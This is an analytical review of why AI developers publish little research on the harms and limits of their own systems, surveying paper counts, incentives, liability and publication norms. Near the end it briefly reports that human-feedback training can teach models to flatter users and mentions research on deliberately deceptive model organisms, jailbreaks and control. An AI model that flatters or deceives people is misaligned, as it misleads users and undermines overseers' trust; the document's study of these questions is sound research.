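# Why AI builders rarely publish on the risks and limits of their own systems

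## The question and the explanations on offer

Universities, companies, government institutes and charities publish a large amount of research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It covers biased decisions, false answers, lost privacy, criminal misuse, accidents, and the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. But AI builders seem to publish few papers on how their own systems fail, whom those systems harm and what legal exposure they create. An "AI builder" here is a person or organisation that designs, trains or deploys an AI system, whether at a university or a company.

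The scarcity is odd, because builders see more of their own systems than anyone else does. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) write in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* that firms have a "privileged vantage point" from which they can spot shortcomings that outsiders may miss. Companies develop most of the leading models, outsiders often struggle to reproduce or audit them, and some faults, such as toxic language, may appear only in very large models. Companies also employ most of the people trained to find such faults, since nearly 70% of those with a doctorate in AI go into industry. Outsiders usually have only the finished product, without the training data, failed tests and user complaints that the builder has.

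### Three things that get confused

Suppose a university laboratory builds a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a hospital installs it. A paper on why such programs lose accuracy when they move from one hospital to another would be research on AI risk in general. Anyone can write it, and it need not mention the laboratory's program. The laboratory's own paper will describe the program and its accuracy, and may concede near the end that all the X-rays came from one city, which is a remark on method. Many papers carry such remarks in a limitations section, and some add an impact statement, which discusses the work's possible consequences for society.

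But suppose the laboratory goes back a year later, finds out which patients the program missed and whether doctors had stopped checking its answers, asks who would be liable, and publishes all this. That is own-system risk research, meaning published work by builders on the harms, failures or limits of a system they made. It is also post-deployment research, because it studies the system in real use. Builders can study their own systems before release too, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime.

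The general literature has two main branches. Responsible AI research covers the ethical, social and legal sides of the technology, including fairness, accountability and whether anyone can explain a system's decisions. AI safety research is mostly technical work on preventing harmful behaviour or misuse, though studies define it differently. A 2016 definition, which *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes and revises, includes any AI research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks", including policy research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a narrower category, "safe AI development", meaning technical work to make systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It excludes work on reducing the risks of systems already in use. A count based on this definition could therefore double without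 any new papers on how released products affect their users. The number of safety papers is growing, but that alone does not show whether builders study their own systems.

### How machine learning publishes

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning, in which systems learn from data. Researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. The largest conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are annual. Authors submit by a fixed deadline, three to five reviewers typically score the paper, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs the scores, comments and reply. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, point out that OpenReview, the website that hosts much of this process, prominently displays the average score, which inevitably affects the decisions that follow.

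NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main conference in 2025, according to *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), and ICML received 26,600 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that by November 2026, submissions to the next ICLR seemed likely to exceed 60,000. To review this many papers, conferences ask one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer. So the people who apply the field's standards are mostly the people who write its papers, and a habit that most authors share will tend to survive review.

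One such habit is reporting benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring, and a typical paper shows that a new method beats earlier ones on several of them. A hurried reviewer can check a table of scores more easily than an account of what went wrong in a hospital. The hospital study is also harder to publish while it is still relevant. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) argues that the yearly conference cycle already struggles to keep up with the shrinking life of AI research. A post-deployment study cannot begin until the system is released, and the builder may have replaced the system by the time the study is published.

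However, a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models, could publish a study of its own product's failures without waiting for a conference or persuading a reviewer. Authors commonly post preprints, which reviewers have not yet approved, on public servers such as arXiv. Su and colleagues, who name OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, say that frontier labs release much of their work as research reports without peer review. Companies also issue system cards, their own reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

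### What a company gains and loses by publishing

Publishing research gives a company's rivals knowledge that the company paid for, and it can undermine a patent or reveal a secret. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of company publishing, many of them about drugs, biotechnology and chemicals, and sorts the rewards into five kinds. A company that publishes gains access to university scientists, who share more readily with people who share back. It attracts researchers, some of whom accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. It can block a rival's patent, since nobody can patent what is already in print. It earns a reputation with investors and partners. It also sells more, because doctors trust an article in a leading medical journal more than an advertisement.

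Drug companies also publish because papers help them win regulatory approval. In one sample of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2004, each drug had an average of about 19 publications. A general-purpose chatbot needs no such approval in the United States, so its maker lacks this reason to publish trials of it.

Most of these rewards come from publishing good news. A company looks competent to recruits, investors and customers when it reports a method that works, but not when it reports that its product misleads people. Rotolo and colleagues' scheme has one partial exception. A firm that describes a problem in public may draw outside researchers into solving it, which is cheaper than solving it alone. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives the AI example of OPT, a family of language models from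 Meta, whose makers expected that opening the models to outsiders could speed work on bias and toxic language.

Unfavorable findings can also become evidence in court. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents during a stage called discovery. Internet platforms could often stop a case before discovery because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from suits over what their users post. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost that advantage. Courts in New Mexico and California allowed claims about the design of its products, the cases proceeded to discovery, and the New Mexico jury saw internal company documents.

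The total in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) combines a $25 billion penalty over users' privacy, which Meta expects to overturn on appeal, and a $17 billion settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Olson writes that legal experts believe Section 230 does not apply to AI because a model creates its own content, so an AI company could face ordinary claims of negligence or of selling a defective product. Records of internal warnings and tests would then help judges and juries reach their findings. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, the lesson for company lawyers is that every internal debate over features that hold users' attention is now potential evidence.

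A company can go further and stop doing the research. In September 2021, during the uproar over Instagram and teenagers, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether the company should end its research on mental health harms to users, according to Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes a later email in which he remarked that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of" this. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a Meta data analyst gave a milder reason for not publishing, having seen people misread and misrepresent such research after a famous leak. These examples concern social media, so they establish a motive that AI companies could share, but not what those companies have done.

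Liability can discourage companies from studying the risks of their products, but it can also encourage them to. Carmakers are liable for defects, so they test their cars thoroughly before selling them, and Ahmed and colleagues cite scholars who apply the same reasoning to AI firms. Under this argument, companies could still keep the results private.

### Five explanations and how to test them

Given these gains and losses, the incentive explanation is that builders publish what benefits them. If this explanation is right, companies should publish where a paper helps sales or eases dealings with regulators, and stay silent where it invites liability. Delaney and colleagues add usefulness as a motive, since some safety work improves the product. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Company papers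 should therefore cover such topics often and harms to users rarely. Besiroglu and colleagues give reasons to expect the market to do little about this gap. Customers and regulators find AI risks hard to judge, some harms are too diffuse for any one firm to bear the cost, and the first product to market may earn more than the most carefully tested one. Incentives also affect university builders, who compete for novelty and prestige. A follow-up study of last year's program offers little of either.

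Confidentiality is a separate explanation, although people often confuse the two. In this case the researcher wants to publish but is not allowed to, because of trade secrets, contracts, users' privacy or security. Openness was long the default in AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found that when researchers did withhold results, the reason was usually intellectual property, and asked whether security might sometimes justify delaying or withholding publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described a community with strong norms of sharing and growing worries about misuse. Delaney and colleagues list reasons a company might now have for keeping safety work private: attackers could learn how to defeat a safeguard, competitors or foreign governments could use the findings to build stronger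 systems, and sometimes nobody wants to go to the trouble of writing a paper. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) criticizes the trade-secret argument, noting that firms made the same objection to openness in computer security, where openness spread anyway without apparently crippling the industry.

The confidentiality and incentive explanations both predict that academics will publish far more on risk than companies do, so finding that difference would not show which explanation is right. Besiroglu and colleagues expect academics to be more candid because a company's paper on its model's limits could both disclose intellectual property and hurt the company's standing in the market. What companies do publish is better evidence. A training method is normally a more valuable secret than the discovery that a product treats some customers unfairly, so a company concerned mainly with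 secrecy should be at least as reluctant to publish the method. Companies that publish their methods but not the unfairness must have some other reason. University laboratories provide a second test, because many of them have no trade secrets to protect. If they also neglect the faults of what they build, confidentiality cannot be the main cause.

One explanation is publication norms, a field's shared expectations about what a paper must contain and what earns acceptance. On this view, nobody asks authors for research on the risks of their own systems and reviewers do not reward it, so authors spend their pages on benchmark results. This is the easiest explanation to test, because conferences sometimes change their rules. If norms are the main cause, a new requirement to discuss harms should change what papers from both universities and companies contain. But the requirement may change the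 text of papers without changing the research, since authors can meet it with two stock sentences. Conference rules also do not bind a frontier lab that publishes on its own website.

Disciplinary identity is researchers' sense of which questions belong to their field. An engineer may believe that the job is to make the program accurate, and that harm is a question for ethicists, lawyers or social scientists. Separate conferences make this explanation somewhat plausible. Ahmed and colleagues treat three leading responsible AI conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) separately from the ten conventional AI conferences in their comparison. This is weak evidence, though, because the chemists who make a drug and the doctors who test it also meet separately. Asking researchers would give better evidence. If identity is the main cause, they should call risk someone else's job even when they can speak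 without worrying about employers or reviewers. If they instead say that the question is theirs but they lack time, credit or permission, the cause is something else.

It is also possible that nothing has gone wrong. Specialisation may be an efficient division of labour, in which builders build and people with other training and no stake in the product look for faults. Besiroglu and colleagues make part of this case, describing scrutiny by industry and academia as complementary because companies can watch how a system behaves at scale among real users, while academics can criticise it independently of those who have invested in it. An explanation based on disciplinary identity requires only that builders believe others are doing the job, but this one requires that the others can do it and that builders use what they find. If it is right, outside research should cover the harms that builders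 leave alone, and its findings should turn up in later products, for instance as citations in company patents. The hardest case for this view is a harm visible only in a company's own usage records, which outside specialists cannot study unless the company gives them access.

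## How many papers on risk there are and who writes them

Papers on AI safety are a small but fast-growing part of machine learning. In 2019, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,701 papers, of which nine (0.3%) were about safety. In 2026, ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979, of which 999 (8.3%) were about safety. NeurIPS is not included in the 2026 figures because it meets at the end of the year. The counts come from a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which classified papers by their titles and abstracts. Of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted over the period, it classed 2,328 as safety papers. The most common subject was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, followed by methods of training models to behave as intended.

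Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers were linked to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 were, although the search misses roughly a tenth of such links. Over the whole period, researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Together these make up about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers have authors from more than one of these companies.

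So reviewers do accept research on risk, which counts against the simplest version of the publication-norms explanation. But the papers they accept look much like other machine learning papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by subject and method. About 94% of the safety papers relied on scores that a computer calculates, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the abstracts on AI ethics. Publication norms may therefore still discourage the hospital study from the earlier example while rewarding a new way to attack or repair a chatbot.

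Older estimates of the amount of safety research are lower. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) searched a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from the same project that 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of those by Chinese authors. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Safety research roughly quadrupled over those years, but its share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

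The share has not necessarily risen from 2% to 8% since then, because the two figures cover different sets of papers. ETO measured safety papers as a share of all AI articles, from every sort of journal and conference, while the newer count covers only three selective conferences. This is why ETO's share was lower, even though its very broad definition of safety, which included fairness and explainable machine learning, should have produced a higher one.

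### How the definition changes the answer

Silva and Oduro's data show how much the definition alone changes the share of papers on ethics and safety. They first sorted every paper by its main subject and kept doubtful cases. This put 5,202 papers under ethics and 3,172 under safety, together 12.1% of the total. They then removed papers in which the concern was only a side note, which lowered the share to 9.2%.

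Safety papers account for 3.1%, and most of the remaining papers are about ethics, including fairness and privacy. Papers with evidence from deployed AI systems make up 0.8% of the safety papers and 4.8% of the ethics papers, or about 220 papers altogether.

| What counts as a paper on risk | Papers | Share of all 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or ethics, first pass | 8,374 | 12.1% |
| Safety or ethics, after the second pass | 6,408 | 9.2% |
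| Ethics only | 4,226 | 6.1% |
| Safety only | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Safety or ethics, with evidence from deployed systems | about 220 | 0.3% |

The largest share is about forty times the smallest. All the figures are based on abstracts, so a study that mentions a deployed system only in its main text would not be counted in the bottom row. The second pass is also less certain than the first. When Silva and Oduro ran a different language model on a sample, the two models agreed on 98% of first-pass decisions to keep or drop a paper, but on only 85% of second-pass decisions about whether the concern was central. Chance alone would produce much of that 85%. A human reader who examined 34 of the disagreements sided with the original model in 29.

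Definitions can also separate research on a safety tool from research on its failures. Several papers in the collection found that toxicity filters, and training meant to make models behave better, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Their authors described this as an ethics problem, so a count of safety papers leaves them out. This is part of Silva and Oduro's larger argument that the field's idea of safety excludes harm to Black people. They deliberately adopted a narrow definition of safety because companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. That definition classifies most work on social bias as ethics, so they checked the wording of the abstracts separately. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety issue.

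### How much companies publish

The most detailed evidence on companies concerns responsible AI rather than safety. Ahmed and colleagues began with 1,771 firms that held at least one US patent in AI. They collected the firms' 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022, on any subject. For comparison, they collected 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading computer science universities.

There were too many papers to read, so the researchers trained two programs to recognise responsible AI research. The training set had 930 responsible AI papers from the FAccT, AIES and EAAMO conferences, plus 6,425 other papers. One program, SciBERT, is a language model trained on scientific articles, and it scored each paper based on its abstract. The other, XGBoost, used the title and the name of the journal or conference. SciBERT's score made up 70% of the final score and XGBoost's 30%, and a paper with a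 final score above 50% counted as responsible AI.

Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 results by hand and found that 92.4% were correct. However, responsible AI papers are so rare that a program that never found one would also be right most of the time. The stronger evidence is that two other methods gave the same overall pattern: a search for more than 170 terms suggested by eight experts, and classification by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

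A harder problem is that the choice of examples may have made the programs better at recognising a university's way of writing about responsible AI than a company's. About four-fifths of the papers at the three conferences have no company author, and XGBoost was also given each paper's venue. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their examples might miss some topics that companies study. The keyword search does not depend on those examples, but the experts who chose its terms came largely from the same research community.

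Of the 1,771 firms, 519 had published at least one AI paper. Of those, 65.5% had published none on responsible AI in 13 years. This may be partly because many firms publish little. If one AI paper in forty is about responsible AI, a firm with ten AI papers has more than three chances in four of having none on the subject, even if it cares about the subject as much as other firms do.

The 100 firms with the most AI papers are a better comparison, because they published about as much ordinary AI research as the leading universities. On average, they still published less on responsible AI than those universities. Giving more weight to highly cited papers barely changed the gap.

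But the firms differed greatly, and IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates comparable to elite universities. Of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, half had at least one company author and six had only company authors. Ten had a Google author and nine had a Microsoft author. Ahmed and colleagues think it plausible that firms release only their better papers, which would help explain why some firms do better when measured by citations. Google is also among the largest producers of safety research in ETO's data.

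These exceptions make it hard to explain the gap by fear of lawsuits alone. Google has at least as much to lose in court as a small software firm, yet it publishes far more. Large companies can afford researchers whose job is to study responsible AI, and that probably matters too. A company can also publish on algorithmic fairness for years without revealing anything about its own products, in which case the legal risk is small.

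The universities' lead may also exist because their five million papers came from every department, including law and philosophy. A philosopher's article on machine ethics counts toward the university total, even though the philosopher has never built an AI system. The gap between companies and universities could therefore be large even if engineers in both places wrote about risk equally rarely.

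### Companies at the conferences

Fewer firms publish at the responsible AI conferences than at the mainstream ones, but the raw counts overstate the difference because the responsible AI conferences are much smaller. For 2018 to 2022, Ahmed and colleagues found authors from 33 firms at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO, compared with more than 250 at each of the ten mainstream conferences. The three responsible AI conferences published 851 papers in total over those years, and the ten mainstream ones published 63,526. FAccT had about one firm for every 12 papers, while a mainstream conference of average size with 250 firms would have had about one for every 25.

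The share of papers with a company author is a fairer measure. From 2018 to 2022, it stayed between roughly 20% and 23% at the responsible AI conferences but rose from 29% to 37% at the mainstream ones, so companies were under-represented in responsible AI research and the gap widened. Ahmed and colleagues also gathered 36,022 responsible AI papers from a much wider range of journals and conferences, and found company authors on about 15% or fewer each year.

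Companies may have been less under-represented than this suggests, because these counts cover only peer-reviewed papers. Ahmed and colleagues mention Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with a written set of principles, as an example of serious company research, but their own count excludes it because Anthropic released it as a preprint. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) addresses this by adding preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers to its collection of safety papers. Neither approach can find research that a company did and never released. Ahmed and colleagues' data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they cover only the period before companies rushed to sell chatbots.

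### What the topics suggest about motive

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 10,408 responsible AI abstracts written only by university researchers with those of 391 written only by company researchers, using several methods that group texts by shared words. Company papers concentrated on explainable AI, bias, algorithmic fairness and how people interact with AI. University papers dealt more with accountability, moral questions and effects on society, and more often used terms connected with human rights and the environment. Both groups wrote about privacy. A Social Science Research Council study looks more closely at which risks five companies leave out.

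This pattern fits the incentive explanation quite well. Customers are more likely to buy a system that can explain its decisions, and such a system may also satisfy regulators. A paper on how much electricity a company's models consume helps with neither. But disciplinary identity would lead to much the same pattern. Engineers can turn explainability and fairness into problems with measurable answers, so they may choose these topics because they see solving such problems as their job. A count of topics can't show whether a company avoids a subject or its staff never thought of it as theirs.

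Ahmed and colleagues repeated the comparison at mainstream AI conferences and found that company and university papers covered largely similar themes, so the two groups do not choose different subjects everywhere. But the similarity may reflect who publishes at these conferences, since the universities' engineers do and their moral philosophers seldom do.

The comparison also leaves out every paper that companies and universities wrote together. Such papers are fairly rare. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examines AI preprints in general and finds far fewer of them than there would be if authors teamed up at random. But 19 of the 25 highly cited papers with a company author also had authors from elsewhere, so the comparison of topics probably misses much of the companies' most influential work on responsible AI.

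### Whether companies use outside research

Patents cite earlier research, so they can show whether builders use what outside specialists find. Ahmed and colleagues searched more than 32 million citations from US patents to scientific papers. The patents had cited 396 university papers on responsible AI from 2010 to 2022, compared with 15,236 on ordinary AI. Among papers with company authors, they had cited 88 on responsible AI and 7,532 on ordinary AI. A separate collection of AI patents, which ended in 2018, cited only 17 university papers and three company papers on responsible AI.

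Patents cite few papers on responsible AI, but few such papers exist. Among university papers, patents cited one on responsible AI for every 38 on ordinary AI. That is close to the one-in-forty ratio that Ahmed and colleagues use as a reference line when they compare how much firms and universities publish. Patents may therefore cite university research on responsible AI roughly in proportion to how much of it there is. For company papers the ratio was lower, about one in 86.

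The patent evidence is only weak evidence against the idea of an efficient division of labour. An inventor can patent a method of detecting bias, but not the conclusion that a product should never go on sale. Companies can also use research in ways other than patenting it. IBM, for example, released a free software toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness.

IBM, Microsoft and Google cited responsible AI papers most often in their patents, and they also published the most. Ahmed and colleagues connect this with "absorptive capacity", a firm's ability to recognise and apply outside knowledge, which firms develop partly by doing their own research. If they are right, a company that leaves all the research to specialists cannot expect to make good use of the results. But large companies also file more patents of every kind, so the correlation may mostly reflect their size.

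Outsiders also write most of the research on how companies try to manage these risks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 such studies, which examine how companies work rather than how a particular system fails. Many are based on interviews or workshops. University researchers took part in 87% of them and company researchers in about 20%. There were two such studies in 2019 and 21 in 2022.

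### Are safety and ethics separate fields?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are by mapping who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for keywords from a safety list and an ethics list, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results. That left 6,442 papers, or 6.3% of the total. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. They labeled authors the same way, based on the papers each had written.

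Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller call the division a "schism" and conclude that the connection between the two sides depends on a few people.

Roytburg and Miller's more detailed results suggest a milder divide. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both communities. Roytburg and Miller also traced connections between authors through shared co-authors, and could link 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author within five steps. That is less than the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random, but slightly more than the 15% they could link among pairs of ethics authors.

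The evidence that a few people are crucial to connecting the safety and ethics communities is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two communities, but the figure was 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. In most networks of co-authors, a few people with many collaborators connect everybody else, so we can learn little from this result about safety and ethics in particular.

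The study gives some support to disciplinary identity as an explanation, since researchers seem to prefer working with people who share their idea of the problem. But both communities in the study already work on risk. The explanation is about builders who study neither subject, and Roytburg and Miller filtered out those builders' papers at the start.

### Whose system is the paper about?

Papers on the limits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are common. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, collected 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and used keywords to narrow them to 64,110. A language model, Llama 3.1, then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limits of language models. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, though it tended to score papers too high. It gave 14,648 papers a score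 of 3 or more. By early 2025, such papers made up over 30% of all papers on language models. Faulty reasoning was the most common subject, followed by poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, false statements, bias and security.

A paper scores 3 if its abstract discusses just one or two limits in moderate detail, without making them its main subject. Of the 64,110 papers, 22.9% scored at least 3, 11.4% scored at least 4, and only 0.9% were entirely about limits. About 61% scored at least 2, a group that includes papers which mention a limit only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. Pointing out what existing models do badly is a normal way to introduce an improvement, and it does authors no harm when someone else built the model.

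Many of these papers are about someone else's model, or could be. Kostikova and colleagues quote one abstract about tricking several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, into producing harmful text, and another reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4V did poorly at diagnosing diseases from medical images. Researchers outside OpenAI could do both studies, so neither depends on the inside knowledge that makes a builder's own account valuable.

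Counting papers on the risks of a builder's own systems requires finding out who made the system in each paper and whether the authors worked there. None of the classifications described here does this. They count a Google researcher's paper on biased language models the same way whether it examines a Google product, a competitor's product or a small model built for the experiment. A university team that trains a small model and studies how it fails would also count as examining its own system, though perhaps nobody else will ever use that model. The closest available figure is the 220 or so papers with evidence from deployed systems in Silva and Oduro's collection, but it does not separate builders' studies of their own products from outsiders' audits.

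## Which risks company papers study and which they leave out

Leading AI companies publish a lot about how models behave in tests but very little about what their products do once people use them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, who work on a project that argues for more corporate disclosure. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

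Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public index of research. The index had no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so Strauss and colleagues added research papers and posts from those two companies' websites, but not system cards or product announcements. They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", and used a language model to discard irrelevant results. This left 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", meaning any work that finds or reduces harm from AI or makes models more dependable, before or after release.

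Many of these papers have authors from several institutions. To avoid counting them several times, Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which gives each institution a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors. Suppose a paper has five authors, three at Google DeepMind, one at Stanford and one at a hospital outside the study. Google DeepMind gets 0.6 of a paper, Stanford gets 0.2, and the hospital's 0.2 isn't counted. Counted this way, the companies have 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. A company no longer gets full credit for a university project that includes one of its researchers, but the method weights all authors equally, whether they ran all the experiments or only commented on a draft.

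The companies' safety work is mostly on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation, which measure what a model can do and where it fails. Throughout the period, the companies published few papers on the effects of released products, and research on bias came mainly from universities. These choices of topic matter to others because the companies' papers are widely read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

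University researchers also do most of their testing before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers. Only about 15% to 35% dealt in any depth with systems in use, for example through user studies or live monitoring, and the proportions were similar for companies and universities.

Tests before release can't replace studies of the finished product, because a model's behaviour depends on the software around it. A company's own chatbot may have filters that disappear when another business builds the same model into a different product. Strauss and colleagues knew of almost no published research on how well those businesses replace the filters. Anthropic's Clio tool analysed real conversations while protecting users' privacy, but it covered the company's consumer app and not traffic from business customers. Benchmarks also mostly find kinds of failure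 that people already know about, because their makers must decide in advance what counts as a failure.

### High-stakes uses and harms

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for words related to eight sensitive subjects. They found such words in 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (6%). The table gives their counts for each subject and the rates calculated from the two totals.

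| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Share also about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28% |
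| Persuasion, flattery and addictive use | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 94% |

Nearly all of the universities' lead comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, which may account for much of the difference in medicine. The companies and universities published at about the same low rate on most other subjects, but the companies published at twice the universities' rate on false statements and coding errors.

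The 4% figure probably overstates how much companies publish about harm in these areas. Only about a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the finance papers were also about safety, and many of the others may present a new tool for doctors or analysts. But the search could also have missed some medical papers, because it relied on keywords such as "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", and a paper about patients might use none of them.

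Neither group had a paper on addictive use or on emotional relationships with chatbots, although plaintiffs had already sued Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in real products.

Some company papers did address these problems. Microsoft published lessons from red-teaming (deliberately attacking) 100 generative AI products to find their weaknesses. Anthropic researchers found that training on people's ratings can teach a model to flatter, because raters sometimes prefer a persuasive answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Each paper could have only one category, and some papers on flattery and persuasion were counted under alignment, so the category counts understate how much companies publish about these problems.

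### Why companies lead in one count and trail in another

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies also have the larger share when each paper counts as one instead of being split among its authors. Yet Ahmed and colleagues found that the companies with the most AI papers published less on responsible AI than leading universities did.

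Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ahmed and colleagues trained their programs on papers from conferences about fairness, accountability and ethics, while Strauss and colleagues also counted alignment, security and testing. An OpenAI paper on training a model to follow instructions would therefore count as safety for Strauss and colleagues, but probably not as responsible AI for Ahmed and colleagues. Strauss and colleagues also found that universities did more on bias, which both studies cover.

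The two studies also cover different companies. Ahmed and colleagues studied patent-holding firms of every kind, while Strauss and colleagues chose five of the most prominent AI developers. Even in the first study, Google and Microsoft did about as well as elite universities. Anthropic and OpenAI may have made a large difference to the results of the second. They account for only 126 of the 1,527 company papers, but if about two-thirds of those 126 were on safety, the other three companies' share of safety papers would be no higher than the universities'.

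Finally, Ahmed and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed papers and stopped in 2022. Strauss and colleagues also counted preprints and research posts, and continued into the years when companies were selling chatbots to the public and had a direct commercial reason to stop them from giving offensive or dangerous answers. So the largest developers may now lead universities in technical safety research while companies in general still trail them in research on ethics.

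The share of a company's publications that are about safety can also change because of what else it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It found that OpenAI's safety share had risen and Anthropic's had fallen. It suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams write more.

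### Which safety research benefits a company

Research on technical safety is similarly clustered. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. These figures come from their corrected version, because an error in their code had left some papers out of the first.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
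| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a model reasons from its internal numbers | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to gain power or resources | 3 |
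| Honesty | Make a model report what it has learned truthfully | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build a misbehaving model on purpose in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do if it worked against its developer | 0 |

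The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. Work on human feedback does all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and more helpful. Companies have less reason to pursue the more speculative work in this area, such as having two AI systems debate while a human judges, because it may take years to benefit them.

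Companies have much worse incentives to study model organisms, which are models deliberately built to have a flaw such as deceptiveness. News that a company has built a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and the research could serve as evidence of negligence after an accident. The problem with multi-agent safety is that if several companies' systems cause an accident together, nobody may be able to tell which company to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it.

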